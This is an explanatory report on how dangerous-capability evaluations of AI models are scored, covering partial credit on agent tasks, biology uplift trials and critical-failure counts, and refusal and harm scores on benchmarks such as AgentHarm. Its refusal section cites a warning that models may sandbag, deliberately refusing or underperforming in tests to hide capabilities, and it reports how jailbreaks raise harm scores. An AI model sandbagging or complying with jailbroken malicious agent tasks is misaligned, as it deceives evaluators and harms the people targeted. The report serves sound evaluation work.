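Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. The benchmark applies them to the final state of the computer, regardless of the order in which the model acted, so that different routes to the same result earn the same credit. A task counts as complete only if the final state passes every checkpoint.

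As with The Last Ones, subtracting the completed tasks gives each model's average score on the tasks it did not complete. In the table, "batched" means the model could take several actions at once.

| Model and setting | Tasks completed | Partial score | Average on incomplete tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, single actions | 18.5% | 49.3% | 38% |
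| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, single actions | 13.9% | 49.1% | 41% |

The choice of measure changes the result by more than 30 points in every row, so one model's completion rate is not comparable with another's partial score.

The two rows for Opus 4.7 show how partial credit can miss a change that matters. Batching raised the completion rate from 13.9% to 18.2%, but the partial score stayed at about 49%, so an evaluator who followed only the partial score would have seen no improvement. The gain was only four or five tasks out of 108, so it could be partly luck. With Opus 4.8, both scores rose.

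Task length also affects completion much more than it affects partial scores. On tasks that take people more than 163 minutes, the completion rate fell to zero for every model in the paper's comparison, even though partial scores stayed high. The models could operate the software, but they lost track of stated constraints, missed information that arrived partway through, and skipped the checks that would have caught their mistakes.

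A typical run may not get halfway even when the average score is about a half. When the researchers examined individual runs, they found that Opus 4.7 had scored zero on 31% of the tasks. Readers can see this only if the evaluator publishes more than the average. *AgentTime* (2026), a study of how well agents manage their own time, lists the scoring rules of several benchmarks, including PaperBench, which asks agents to reproduce research papers. PaperBench has a partial score but no rule for what counts as success, so readers can't calculate a completion rate from it.

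### Why partial credit gives earlier warning

Suppose a task has 20 steps in a strict sequence, the first failure ends the run, and the model has the same conditional step rate p throughout. The end-to-end success rate is p²⁰. At 80% per step it is about 1%, and at 95% it is about 36%. The average number of steps completed is

p + p² + … + p²⁰

because a run completes step k with probability pᵏ. Dividing by 20 gives the average progress.

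| Conditional step rate | Average progress | End-to-end success | Chance that ten runs all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 1% | 89% |
| 85% | 27% | 4% | 67% |
| 90% | 40% | 12% | 27% |
| 95% | 61% | 36% | 1% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | under 0.1% |

An evaluator who makes ten runs and counts completions will probably see none when the model's per-step success rate is 80% or 85%. Completions are likely to appear at about 90%, when the model has already halved its error rate, and halving it again triples the end-to-end success rate. Average progress doubles between 80% and 90%, while completions are still rare, so measuring it gives earlier warning, which is useful if the developer needs months to prepare safeguards.

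The warning isn't perfectly clear, because runs vary a lot in where they stop. The average of ten runs is 4.0 steps at 80%, with a standard error of about 1.3, and 7.9 steps at 90%, with a standard error of about 2.1. Ten runs would usually reveal the improvement but could miss it.

As in the earlier ten-run example, average progress overstates the chance of finishing the task. If each step has a 90% chance of success, average progress is more than three times the chance of finishing.

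### Do sudden jumps come from the metric?

The sharp rise in end-to-end success bears on an older argument about whether AI abilities appear suddenly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so no one could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. If dangerous abilities emerge this way, evaluators may get no warning.

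Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and p rises smoothly as models grow. If the metric requires all L tokens to be correct, the score is approximately

accuracy ≈ p^L

which is the 20-step calculation with tokens in place of steps. For a long answer, this stays near zero for small models and then climbs steeply. The formula assumes that the tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote that this isn't true, but that the approximation still reproduces the general shape of the published jumps.

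"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric can make improvement look abrupt, using arithmetic problems and four models from the GPT-3 family. When the whole answer had to match, ability seemed to appear abruptly on answers of four or five digits. When the same outputs were rescored by roughly how many tokens were wrong, the improvement with model size was smooth. The paper also tested the models on more questions and found that even the smaller ones got whole answers right more often than chance. The original test had too few questions to detect such low success rates, just as ten runs of a task may be too few for an evaluator to see a single completion.

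Schaeffer and colleagues also reviewed the emergent abilities that other researchers had claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92% appeared under two metrics. One gave credit only for an exact match, and the other, a multiple-choice metric, only if the model ranked the correct option first. Google's LaMDA models had shown a jump on some tasks under the multiple-choice metric, but the jump disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues used a score based on the probability the model gave to the right answer.

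Other researchers accept part of this. Quanta Magazine reported that some scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, finds that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but that others remain. For example, copies of a model trained from different random starting points can split into a group that has an ability and a group that lacks it. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a theoretical counterexample, a retrieval task that a model cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers, so no choice of metric would make the improvement gradual.

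For risk, whether the harm depends on the same thing as the metric matters more than whether a jump comes from the metric. If an attack requires every step to succeed, its success rate can rise as steeply as the score on a metric with the same requirement, even when the model improves smoothly on the individual steps. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, evaluators can anticipate many such jumps by measuring the steps. The retrieval task shows the limit of this approach. If a model lacks an ability that one step needs, its success rate on that step can stay at zero and then rise suddenly, so the step score gives little more warning than the end-to-end score.

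### When step counts mislead

Counting steps gives each one equal credit. Suppose the five steps of a task take a skilled person 5, 5, 10, 40 and 240 minutes. A run that completes the first four gets 80% of the credit for 20% of the work. Similarly, 22 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones may not be 69% of the work. The count also depends on how the list's writer divided the task, because splitting an easy step into three raises the score of every run that gets past it.

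A single very hard step causes a more serious problem. Suppose two models attempt a strict 20-step task. The first has an 89% chance of success at every step, and the second has a 95% chance at every step except the tenth, where its chance is only 5%. Both complete 7.3 steps on average. The first model finishes about 10% of its runs and the second about 2%, so on either measure the second looks no more dangerous than the first. But if its developer raises its success rate on the tenth step to 95%, the second model will finish 36% of its runs.

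The average doesn't distinguish these two models, but the conditional step rates do, because one model has a rate of 5% on one step and 95% on the other nineteen. AISI's Cooling Tower simulation, where the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck and the later one sometimes finished, may also have had one step that was much harder than the rest. A low partial score from the first version would have been a poor predictor of how soon a model would complete the attack.

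*OSWorld 2.0* reports how three models fared on the benchmark's ten kinds of difficulty, such as conflicting sources or information that changes partway through. It labels each run "handled" if the model reached the difficulty and dealt with it, "blocked" if it reached the difficulty and failed because of it, and "untested" if it never got there, failed for another reason or took a shortcut past it. A step count gives "blocked" and "untested" the same zero, although only "blocked" is evidence that the model lacks the skill.

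The weights are a matter of judgement too. In *TheAgentCompany*, the people who wrote each task assigned points to its checkpoints by how important each checkpoint seemed, and someone who hadn't worked on the tasks then checked that the points were consistent. That check can catch careless weights, but nobody tested whether the points predict anything, such as how close a run was to success.

The way an evaluator groups the checks affects how much each one counts, even without explicit weights. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark in which web agents gather and present information, calculates four scores from the same checks. Suppose a task has one checkpoint with two checks, both passed, and another with eight checks, two of them passed.

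| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every check passed | no | 0% |
| Share of checkpoints fully passed | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Average share of checks within each checkpoint | (100% + 25%) / 2 | 62.5% |
| Share of all checks passed | 4 of 10 | 40% |

The last two scores both give credit for every check passed, but they differ by more than 20 points because one weights all checkpoints equally and the other weights all checks equally.

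The size of the completion bonus can change which model ranks higher. Suppose one model completes 30% of its tasks and has a weighted share of 40%, while another completes 20% and has a weighted share of 55%. With the bonus of 0.5 used in *TheAgentCompany*, the second model leads by 37.5% to 35%. With a bonus of 0.7, the first leads by 33% to 30.5%.

Checkpoints can also give credit for the wrong thing. *OSWorld 2.0* describes a task that asks for the shortest walking route between several places. If the scoring program checked only the places, a model could earn the credit with a driving route. The researchers looked for such loopholes by hand and with tests written by coding agents. Each task has about 27 checkpoints, any of which could contain a loophole, and a loophole in just one can raise the partial score without making the task complete.

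## Scoring multi-part questions and written plans

Most biological tests stop at a written answer because evaluators can't have someone make a dangerous pathogen to test whether a model's advice works. A model answers questions, or a person writes a plan with the model's help, and graders mark the result. Because nobody carries out the plan, graders can mark every part, but they have to decide how much one wrong part should lower the score.

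### Questions with no partial credit

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, asks about practical problems in virology laboratories. Each question combines an image with several statements that may be true or false. In the "multiple select" version, the model has to select every true statement and no false ones, and a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, this is the most challenging version of the test. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests.)

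Someone who judges 85% of statements correctly will get far fewer than 85% of the questions right. If a question has six statements and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all six right is 0.85^6, or 38%. The table compares three ways of marking the same answers.

| Marking rule | Guessing on each statement | 85% of statements right | 95% of statements right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of statements judged correctly | 50% | 85% | 95% |
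| Question right with at most one mistake | 11% | 78% | 97% |
| Question right only with no mistakes | 2% | 38% | 74% |

The strict rule gives almost no credit for guessing. It also separates strong models better, because raising accuracy on individual statements from 85% to 95% nearly doubles the score on whole questions. But it can make steady progress look abrupt, as exact-match scoring did in the debate about emergent abilities.

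The 38% also depends on the errors being independent. Someone with 85% accuracy makes an average of 0.9 mistakes per six-statement question. If no question has more than one mistake, only 10% of the questions are fully right. If the person gets some questions completely wrong and the rest completely right, 85% are fully right.

Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on the VCT. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) notes that the questions were within their own specialities. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 47.7%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model, and Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%. Anthropic reported 57.4% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 56% for its successor, Mythos 5, in June.

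If every question had six statements and errors were independent, the experts would have judged about 78% of the statements correctly and Mythos Preview about 91%. The model's score is 2.6 times the experts' score, but its lead on individual statements would be only 13 percentage points. Anyone who claims that a model is "more than twice as good as experts" should therefore also report the marking rule.

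The same caution applies to increases in scores over time. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on a text-only subset of the VCT. The top score rose more than fourfold, and OpenAI's o3 did twice as well as expert virologists. On questions with six statements and strict marking, a model's score could rise fourfold, from 10% to 40%, if its accuracy on individual statements rose from 68% to 86%.

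Developers sometimes change the format of a published test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, gives the example of ProtocolQA, a benchmark about laboratory protocols. OpenAI replaced the benchmark's multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. Opus 4.5's score of 90.7% on the multiple-choice version can't be compared with a score on the open-ended one, because the open-ended version gives the model no options to choose from.

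Whether strict marking misstates risk depends on how much damage a mistake would do. An answer that is five-sixths right may be useless if one wrong action would ruin an experiment. But if the reader would notice the mistake or lose only a little time, the answer is nearly as useful as a perfect one, and the strict score understates the model's help.

Some tests have requirements that only matter together. One SecureBio evaluation asks whether a model can design DNA that would work biologically and also get past the screening that DNA suppliers use. Anthropic reported that every model tested could meet one requirement or the other, but none could reliably meet both. Averaging the two scores would have given credit for designs that were useless to an attacker. Mythos 5 later met both requirements for 2 of 10 pathogens on at least one screening method, short of the ten required by Anthropic's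 "low concern" threshold. That threshold measures reliability across pathogens, though an attacker might need only one.

### The best answer or the average answer

Evaluators who ask the same question several times also have to choose between scoring the best answer and scoring the average. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports an average score of 45% on a set of unusual biology questions, and 81% when taking the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic considered the average more faithful because an attacker could not verify which of the 30 answers was correct.

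The same system card gives best-of-five results for two long virology tasks, which also end in written designs. Anthropic uses a score below 50% on these tasks to rule out a dangerous capability, so generous scoring is the cautious choice. The best-of-five score doesn't measure the chance that a user's first answer would be right.

### Marking a plan with a rubric

Graders score a long plan with a rubric, which lists what the plan should contain and the points for each item. In a trial for the Opus 4 system card, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

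| Group | Average rubric score | Uplift over control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70× |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53× |

Uplift here is the assisted group's average score divided by the control group's, so it compares the quality of plans rather than how often people succeed. Anthropic's threat analysis indicated that an uplift of 2.8× or less would keep risk acceptable, while 5× or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic judged the result too close to it to rule out the need for stronger protections.

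A ratio like this depends heavily on the control group's score. If the control group had scored 22% instead of 25%, the same plans from Opus 4 users would have given an uplift of 2.86×, above the lower threshold. The control score also limits the ratio. With a control score of 25%, even perfect plans would give only 4×, so no model could have reached 5× in this trial. If "raw uplift" means the difference between the two scores, 0.8 was also impossible, because the difference could be at most 0.75.

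A rubric score is also weak evidence of whether a plan would work. On a 96-point rubric, a plan could lose two points over one vital detail and still score 98%. Graders therefore also count critical failures, which are errors they judge would each be enough to make the whole effort fail. Every participant in the acquisition trial had at least one. Anthropic later reported that people using Claude 4 models had substantially fewer than the control group.

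### Critical failures from Opus 4 to Mythos Preview

In another trial, biologists with PhD-level training write a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Anthropic has tracked critical failures in this trial across several models. Deloitte designed the trial and its rubric. For Mythos Preview, the rubric had 96 points and 18 checks for critical failures, any one of which would guarantee that the procedure failed. Anthropic calls these checks "gates", but they differ from the gates used in partial credit for agents because failing one doesn't set the score to zero.

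| Model used | Days allowed | Average rubric score | Mean critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 0.61 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 | – | 4.3 |

The two measures can change by very different amounts. Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, the rubric score hardly changed, while critical failures fell by about a fifth. The apparent decline from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 may have had little to do with the models, since the Opus 4.6 group had one day less. The groups were also small, with 10 people using each of those two models and 12 using Mythos Preview.

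Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols by itself, using additional tools. These averaged 4.0 critical failures, ranging from 3 to 5. The result suggests that the human participants were not limiting the model's performance much.

Anthropic has changed the threshold for this trial. Before the Opus 4.5 trial, it registered two results as important signals of growing capability: a rubric score more than double the control group's, and a mean below 4.5 of the 18 possible critical failures (25%). Anthropic called these thresholds highly conservative, because even one critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable. Opus 4.5 came close to the first, with an uplift of 1.97×.

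For Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the failure threshold to 10%, or 1.8 out of 18. It said that, after further analysis and consultation with experts, it considered this figure more representative of the obstacles people face when physically carrying out a complex protocol.

The next result, Mythos Preview's mean of 4.3, would have met the original threshold but was well above the new one. There is a good argument for the stricter threshold, since a group whose plans average four fatal errors has not shown that it can write a workable protocol. But the original threshold was meant to warn of growing capability, and it is much less useful for that if the developer moves it as models approach it. Reporting the result against both thresholds would have preserved the warning while making clear that the protocols still didn't work.

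The biological evaluations Anthropic listed for Mythos 5 in June 2026 did not include the protocol trial, so the series of failure counts doesn't include that model. In a different trial, five teams of three non-experts used Mythos 5 to write plans for biological catastrophes, and every plan had at least one critical gap.

### Why the mean doesn't show how many plans would work

If one critical failure ruins a plan, the share of plans with no critical failures is the important figure. The mean number of critical failures per plan doesn't determine this share. Two simple probability models illustrate this, although neither was fitted to Anthropic's data.

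If failures occur independently and every plan has the same expected number, m, the count roughly follows a Poisson distribution:

P(no failures) = e^(−m)

With a mean of 4.3, this gives 1.4%. But failures may cluster, because a careful writer avoids most of them while a weaker one makes many. A geometric distribution is one way to represent this:

P(no failures) = 1 / (1 + m)

With the same mean, it gives 19%.

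| Mean critical failures | No failures, if independent | No failures, if clustered |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 (original threshold) | 1.1% | 18% |
| 4.3 (Mythos Preview) | 1.4% | 19% |
| 1.8 (new threshold) | 17% | 36% |

Under the first model, lowering the threshold from 4.5 to 1.8 makes a big difference, because a group at 4.5 would almost never produce a workable plan and a group at 1.8 would produce one about a sixth of the time. Under the second model, a group at 4.5 would already produce one almost a fifth of the time.

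Results more extreme than these figures are possible. If every plan failed the same four checks, and the other fourteen caused an average of 0.3 failures, the mean would be 4.3 and no plan would work. At the other extreme, 76% of plans could be perfect and the rest could fail all 18 checks. The first case is worrying in a different way, because if a new model solved those four problems and the remaining failures were independent, about 74% of plans would suddenly have no critical failures.

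The trial results were less spread out than the clustered example. The best protocol in the Mythos Preview trial had two critical failures, and at least ten of the twelve written with that model had four or more. With a mean of 4.3, a result like that would occur about 11% of the time under the Poisson distribution and less than 1% of the time under the geometric one. So the 19% figure is a poor guide to this trial, and the narrow spread fits better with most participants struggling with the same checks.

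Twelve participants are still too few to show that workable plans are rare. With zero successes in twelve, the calculation used earlier for runs that all fail gives a 95% upper bound of 22% on the success rate. Publishing each plan's failure count and how often participants failed each check would show far more than the mean does.

Anthropic uses a different kind of threshold in its trial of plans for biological catastrophes. For Mythos Preview, a single plan would have counted as a notable result if graders judged it credible to execute and substantially improved by the model, and if the results stood out from those of earlier models. This threshold fits the risk better, since one workable plan is enough for one attack. None of the ten participants produced such a plan, but with a sample of ten, the upper bound on the rate of such plans is still 26%. For the five teams that used Mythos 5,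 the corresponding bound on the share of plans without critical gaps is 45%.

The participants' expertise matters too, because a critical failure stops someone who can't recognise it, but an expert might correct it before starting. Anthropic separately asked experts to develop plans with Mythos Preview, and most reached one that they judged to have only narrow gaps. The failure counts from the protocol trial therefore apply to biologists without weapons expertise, and could overstate the obstacles for a specialist using the same model.

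### Whether graders agree

Rubric scores depend on who does the grading. The Opus 4 system card includes a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, with answers graded by hand by outside experts. Opus 4 beat human experts on 17 of them, compared with 18 for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic said the scoring had low reliability because humans did the grading. Grading errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap between these scores and the threshold of 27, but a difference of one question is very weak evidence that one model is better than the other.

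Published scores for the protocol trial have also changed. Anthropic originally gave the Opus 4.5 group an average score of 0.668 and 5.8 critical failures, but three months later it listed the same group at 0.61 and 5.6. The change in score is nearly two-thirds the size of the later gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. If the control group's score stayed the same, the change would also reduce the uplift from 1.97× to about 1.8×.

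Small grading errors matter most for plans that are nearly right. If a grader runs 18 checks on a perfect plan, with an independent 2% chance of wrongly recording a failure on each, there is a 30% chance that the plan will get at least one failure. These errors would raise the mean number of failures by only 0.36, but they can seriously distort the count of workable plans. Missing a real failure is more dangerous, because the grader may pass a plan that wouldn't work or overlook a weakness that later models could fix.

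A simple percentage of agreement can make graders look more consistent than they are. If two graders each recorded failures at random on 24% of checks, which is the rate for Mythos Preview, they would still agree on about 64% of checks. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 90% observed agreement, kappa is about 0.73, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

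Graders can also agree on scores when the rubric measures the wrong thing. On one of the long virology tasks, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, just below Anthropic's benchmark of 0.80 for notable capability, while Mythos Preview had scored 0.81. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers and often left out small steps that earned points on the rubric. Anthropic did not consider the lower score evidence of a loss of ability. If a model knows a step but leaves it out, a user may still get it by asking a follow-up question, so the rubric could understate the risk.

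### What STREAM asks developers to disclose

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It covers how developers report chemical and biological benchmarks, and makes no judgement about whether the tests themselves are good. For scoring, it asks developers to state

- the number of questions, their type and the scoring method
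- how the developer created the grading criteria and checked their quality
- for human grading, who the graders were, how they worked and how often they agreed
- for grading by an AI model, which model did it, how it was modified, how the process worked and whether anyone compared its marks with those of people or other automatic graders.

STREAM also calls for representative results such as the mean and maximum, a measure of uncertainty, and the number of runs. It calls for developers to state what results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, what findings would prove their conclusions wrong, and whether they registered those conditions in advance. Readers can see the change in threshold from 4.5 to 1.8 in Anthropic's protocol trial only because Anthropic published both figures. Its account of the trial for Mythos Preview gives the group sizes, number of checks and best result, but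 no figure for agreement between graders.

The standard was not designed for trials like this one, in which people write plans with a model's help, and an appendix offers only preliminary guidance on them. McCaslin and colleagues still use Anthropic's acquisition trial as an example of a test that could provide valuable information but may be less useful if outsiders can't examine the method.

Some of that method has to stay secret, because a detailed list of critical failures could help an attacker avoid them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers show sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement in the model's report. Developers should rarely need to keep the agreement between graders secret, since readers can't learn what was in the plans from a single percentage.

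## How refusals are counted in harmful multi-step tasks

A model can score zero on a dangerous task because it is unable to do the task or because it refuses. Evaluators measuring capability need to keep refusals from lowering the score, while those measuring how often a model complies with harmful requests count refusals as part of the result. If one score covers both capability and compliance, a weak model and a capable model that usually refuses can get the same score.

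The two models are not equally safe, because a model that refuses a request in testing may later comply with it. Users find jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) also warns that a model may "sandbag", deliberately refusing or underperforming in tests, which hides a capability that surfaces after release.

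### AgentHarm's three scores

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 explicitly malicious tasks for AI agents, in 11 categories that include fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Each task needs two to eight different tools, usually in a particular order. The tools are imitations, so a run does no real harm. Each task has four versions, 440 in total, which differ in how detailed the request is and whether it includes a hint.

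In one fraud task, the model has to find a supplier of forged documents and place an order by email. A program checks whether the model used all the necessary tools, used them in the right order and wrote to the right address. A language model grader then checks whether the email places the order. Runs that pass only some checks get partial credit. Andriushchenko and colleagues use language model graders only for narrow questions like this one, because such graders can be biased or poorly calibrated when they grade a whole output.

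The benchmark reports three figures:

- The harm score is the average score over all runs, including refused ones.
- The refusal rate is the share of runs in which a separate language-model judge finds a refusal. A moral caveat followed by help doesn't count.
- The non-refusal harm score is the average over the remaining runs.

If r is the refusal rate, then

harm score = r × (average score of refused runs) + (1 − r) × (non-refusal harm score)

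Every harmful task also has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. Models rarely refuse the harmless tasks, so these give a separate estimate of what a model can do. GPT-4o, for example, averaged 90.1% on the harmful tasks it didn't refuse and 89.9% on the harmless ones.

### Two models with the same harm score

Suppose two models both have a harm score of 0.3. One refuses 70% of the tasks and completes the rest, while the other never refuses but gets only 30% of the way through each task.

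| | Capable model that often refuses | Weak model that never refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 70% | 0% |
| Non-refusal harm score | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Harm score | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Tasks completed | 30% | 0% |
| Harm score without refusals | up to 1.0 | 0.3 |

The capable model is already more dangerous if only finished tasks do harm, and a jailbreak could more than triple its score. Asking again may also help a malicious user if refusals vary from run to run. If the model refuses each task in 70% of runs, independently, five tries will produce at least one completed task 83% of the time.

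Andriushchenko and colleagues' results contain two real pairs like this. The models date from 2024, so their scores say little about current systems.

| Model | Harm score | Refusal rate | Non-refusal harm score | Harm score with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.2% | 0.8% | 62.7% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.5% | 22.0% | 77.5% | 68.8% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 14.0% | 70.5% | 45.7% | 15.0% |
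| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 85.2% | 91.0% | 68.7% |

Llama-3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost the same harm score without a jailbreak. A jailbreak multiplied Claude's score by five but barely changed Llama's, partly because Llama still refused 63% of the tasks. Llama also scored only 44.3% on the harmless tasks, so its harm score would probably have stayed well below Claude's even if it had refused nothing.

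*SafeArena* (2025), a test of agents that use websites, also measures refusals separately from completed tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed fewer harmful tasks than other models, partly because it refused more than 57% of the time.

Evaluators can't substitute refusal rates from ordinary chat tests for rates measured on multi-step tasks. When Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote some of their tasks as requests for a written answer, GPT-4o's refusal rate rose from 50% to 73%. A developer who tested only chat would have overestimated how often the model refuses to carry out the tasks.

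### Problems with leaving out refused runs

The non-refusal harm score is a less reliable measure of ability for a model that refuses often, because it depends on very few tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 91.0% on the public test set, where it accepted about 39 of 264 tasks, but only 37.4% on a private set, where it accepted about 35 of 132. Each underlying task appears in four versions, so the 39 accepted tasks could cover as few as ten distinct ones.

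The accepted tasks may also be easier or harder than the refused ones. Other results give a steadier estimate of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ability. It scored 82.0% on the harmless tasks. With the jailbreak, it refused less than a fifth of the harmful tasks, and its non-refusal score was 81.9% on the public set and 80.7% on the private set.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of when agents decide to use tools, has the same problem with small samples. It measures how often a model's response is harmful when the model has called a tool. For Mistral-7B the rate was 100%, but from only 23 cases, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 85.7% to 100%. The rate also depends on the cut-off for harm. A judge scores each response from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or higher counts as harmful, although a 3 can mean only that the content relates to the request. The paper therefore recalculates the rate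 with a cut-off of 4.

Models sometimes refuse a harmful task without saying so. Andriushchenko and colleagues saw GPT-4o write a post discouraging self-harm when the task was to encourage it. If the judge finds no refusal in such a run, the low score counts as a lack of ability, and the non-refusal harm score understates what the model could do.

Developers also want to know whether a safeguard makes a model refuse harmless work. *AgentHarm* gives zero for a refused harmless task. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), which compares defences for agents, calculates the harmless-task score with and without refused runs. Much of the drop in performance under these defences came from refusals rather than failed attempts. The paper also combines the harmless-task score S and the harm score H into one number:

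combined score = 2 × S × (1 − H) / (S + 1 − H)

In the invented example, the capable model scores 0.82 if it completes every harmless task, and the weak model scores 0.42 if it also gets 30% of the way through the harmless tasks. That ranking makes sense for a company choosing a model to deploy, but the higher-ranked model would be more dangerous if its refusals stopped working.

### When a model refuses partway through

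An agent may take several actions before it refuses, so the refusal judge in *AgentHarm* examines every message. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), a later study that uses the benchmark, explains that a refusal at any point marks the whole task as refused. The harm score still gives credit for whatever the model did in that run.

Treating every refused run as safe can miss much of the measured harm. In one of *AgentHarm*'s attack conditions, Claude 3 Opus had a refusal rate of 84.5%, a non-refusal harm score of 84.0% and an overall harm score of 29.5%. The runs without a refusal account for only 13 points of the overall score (0.155 × 84.0). The other 16.5 points, more than half of the total, must come from runs marked as refused, which had an average harm score of nearly 20%.

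Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that a late refusal matters more for an agent than for a chatbot. A chatbot that stops halfway may already have given away the dangerous information, whereas an agent that stops may leave the task unfinished. This argument holds when the harm comes at the end of the task. Suppose one agent is asked to move stolen money in five steps and refuses after the third, before any money moves. Another is asked to send threats to five people and refuses after sending three. Both agents complete three of five steps and then refuse, but only the second has harmed anyone.

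Neither the refusal rate nor the share of steps completed can separate these runs. An evaluator could separate them by marking in advance which steps do harm by themselves and reporting how often the model reaches one. Preparatory steps would still be worth recording, because they are evidence of ability and because another person or model might be able to complete the task.

Long runs also give the judge more chances to record a refusal that didn't happen, just as extra checks on a written plan give graders more chances to record a false failure. Scoring harm separately limits the effect of these errors, because a false refusal doesn't lower the harm score.

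### Scoring each turn or the whole conversation

An evaluator can score each turn of a conversation (a user's message and the model's reply) or give the whole conversation one result. Suppose a model has 100 conversations of ten turns each, and 20 of the 1,000 replies are unsafe. The unsafe rate per turn is 2%, but the share of conversations with an unsafe reply can range from 2%, if the 20 replies fill two conversations, to 20%, if each is in a different conversation.

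The right measure for a conversation depends on whether a single unsafe reply is enough to cause harm or the user needs the model's help at every turn. In the second case, counting the conversation as a failure if any reply is unsafe can greatly overstate how often users get what they need, just as pass@k can be far higher than pass^k.

Scoring turns separately can also understate the risk, because replies that look harmless individually may be dangerous together. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026) uses a language model to read the full conversation and label the earlier turns whose information was reused or combined in the final failure. The model leaves out turns that merely contain alarming words.

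Reporting how replies change from turn to turn preserves information that an overall failure rate loses. *TAF-MED* (2026) uses three-turn conversations to test whether models keep refusing people who say they intend to treat themselves medically. It reports transition rates, for example how often the third reply is unsafe after two safe ones, and how often a model recovers after an unsafe second reply. A model that gives an unsafe reply immediately and one that does so later can have the same overall failure rate but different transition rates. To calculate confidence intervals, the paper resamples whole scenarios and keeps their turns together, so it doesn't treat three related replies as independent observations.

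### Bounds on an unsafe result over many turns

If an evaluator knows only the chance of an unsafe reply at each turn, those chances still limit the risk for the whole conversation. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on safety training for conversations, uses the union bound:

P(at least one unsafe reply) ≤ P(turn 1 unsafe) + P(turn 2 unsafe) + …

This holds regardless of how the turns influence one another. If each of ten turns has a 2% chance of an unsafe reply, the chance of at least one in the conversation is at most 20%. It reaches 20% when every unsafe reply is in a different conversation, as in the case above. At 50 turns the limit reaches 100%, so it no longer excludes any possible value.

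Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, start from a stronger condition. Let p be the lowest chance that the model stays safe for one more turn, whatever has been said so far and whichever allowed message the attacker sends. Then

P(all k turns safe) ≥ p^k

The multiplication doesn't require independence, because every conditional probability in the chain rule is at least p. With p = 0.95, the chance of staying safe is at least 60% over 10 turns, 36% over 20 and 8% over 50. If 95% were only the average chance of staying safe at each turn, the union bound would guarantee 50% over 10 turns and nothing over 20. For dangerous tasks, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues similarly require a limit on the success rate at each step to hold after every possible history.

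Liu and colleagues improve on p^k by grouping similar points in conversations into clusters. In their example, a worst case of 0.9 per turn guarantees only a 12% chance of staying safe for all 20 turns. If 17 of those turns stay within a cluster and are each at least 98% safe, and three move between clusters and are each at least 70% safe, the guarantee doubles to 24%. They tested the method on six older models, using 100 conversations per setting. The last column below shows results under the stronger of two attacks.

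| Model | Turns | Guarantee from p^k | Improved guarantee | Conversations that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 44% | 55% | 78% |
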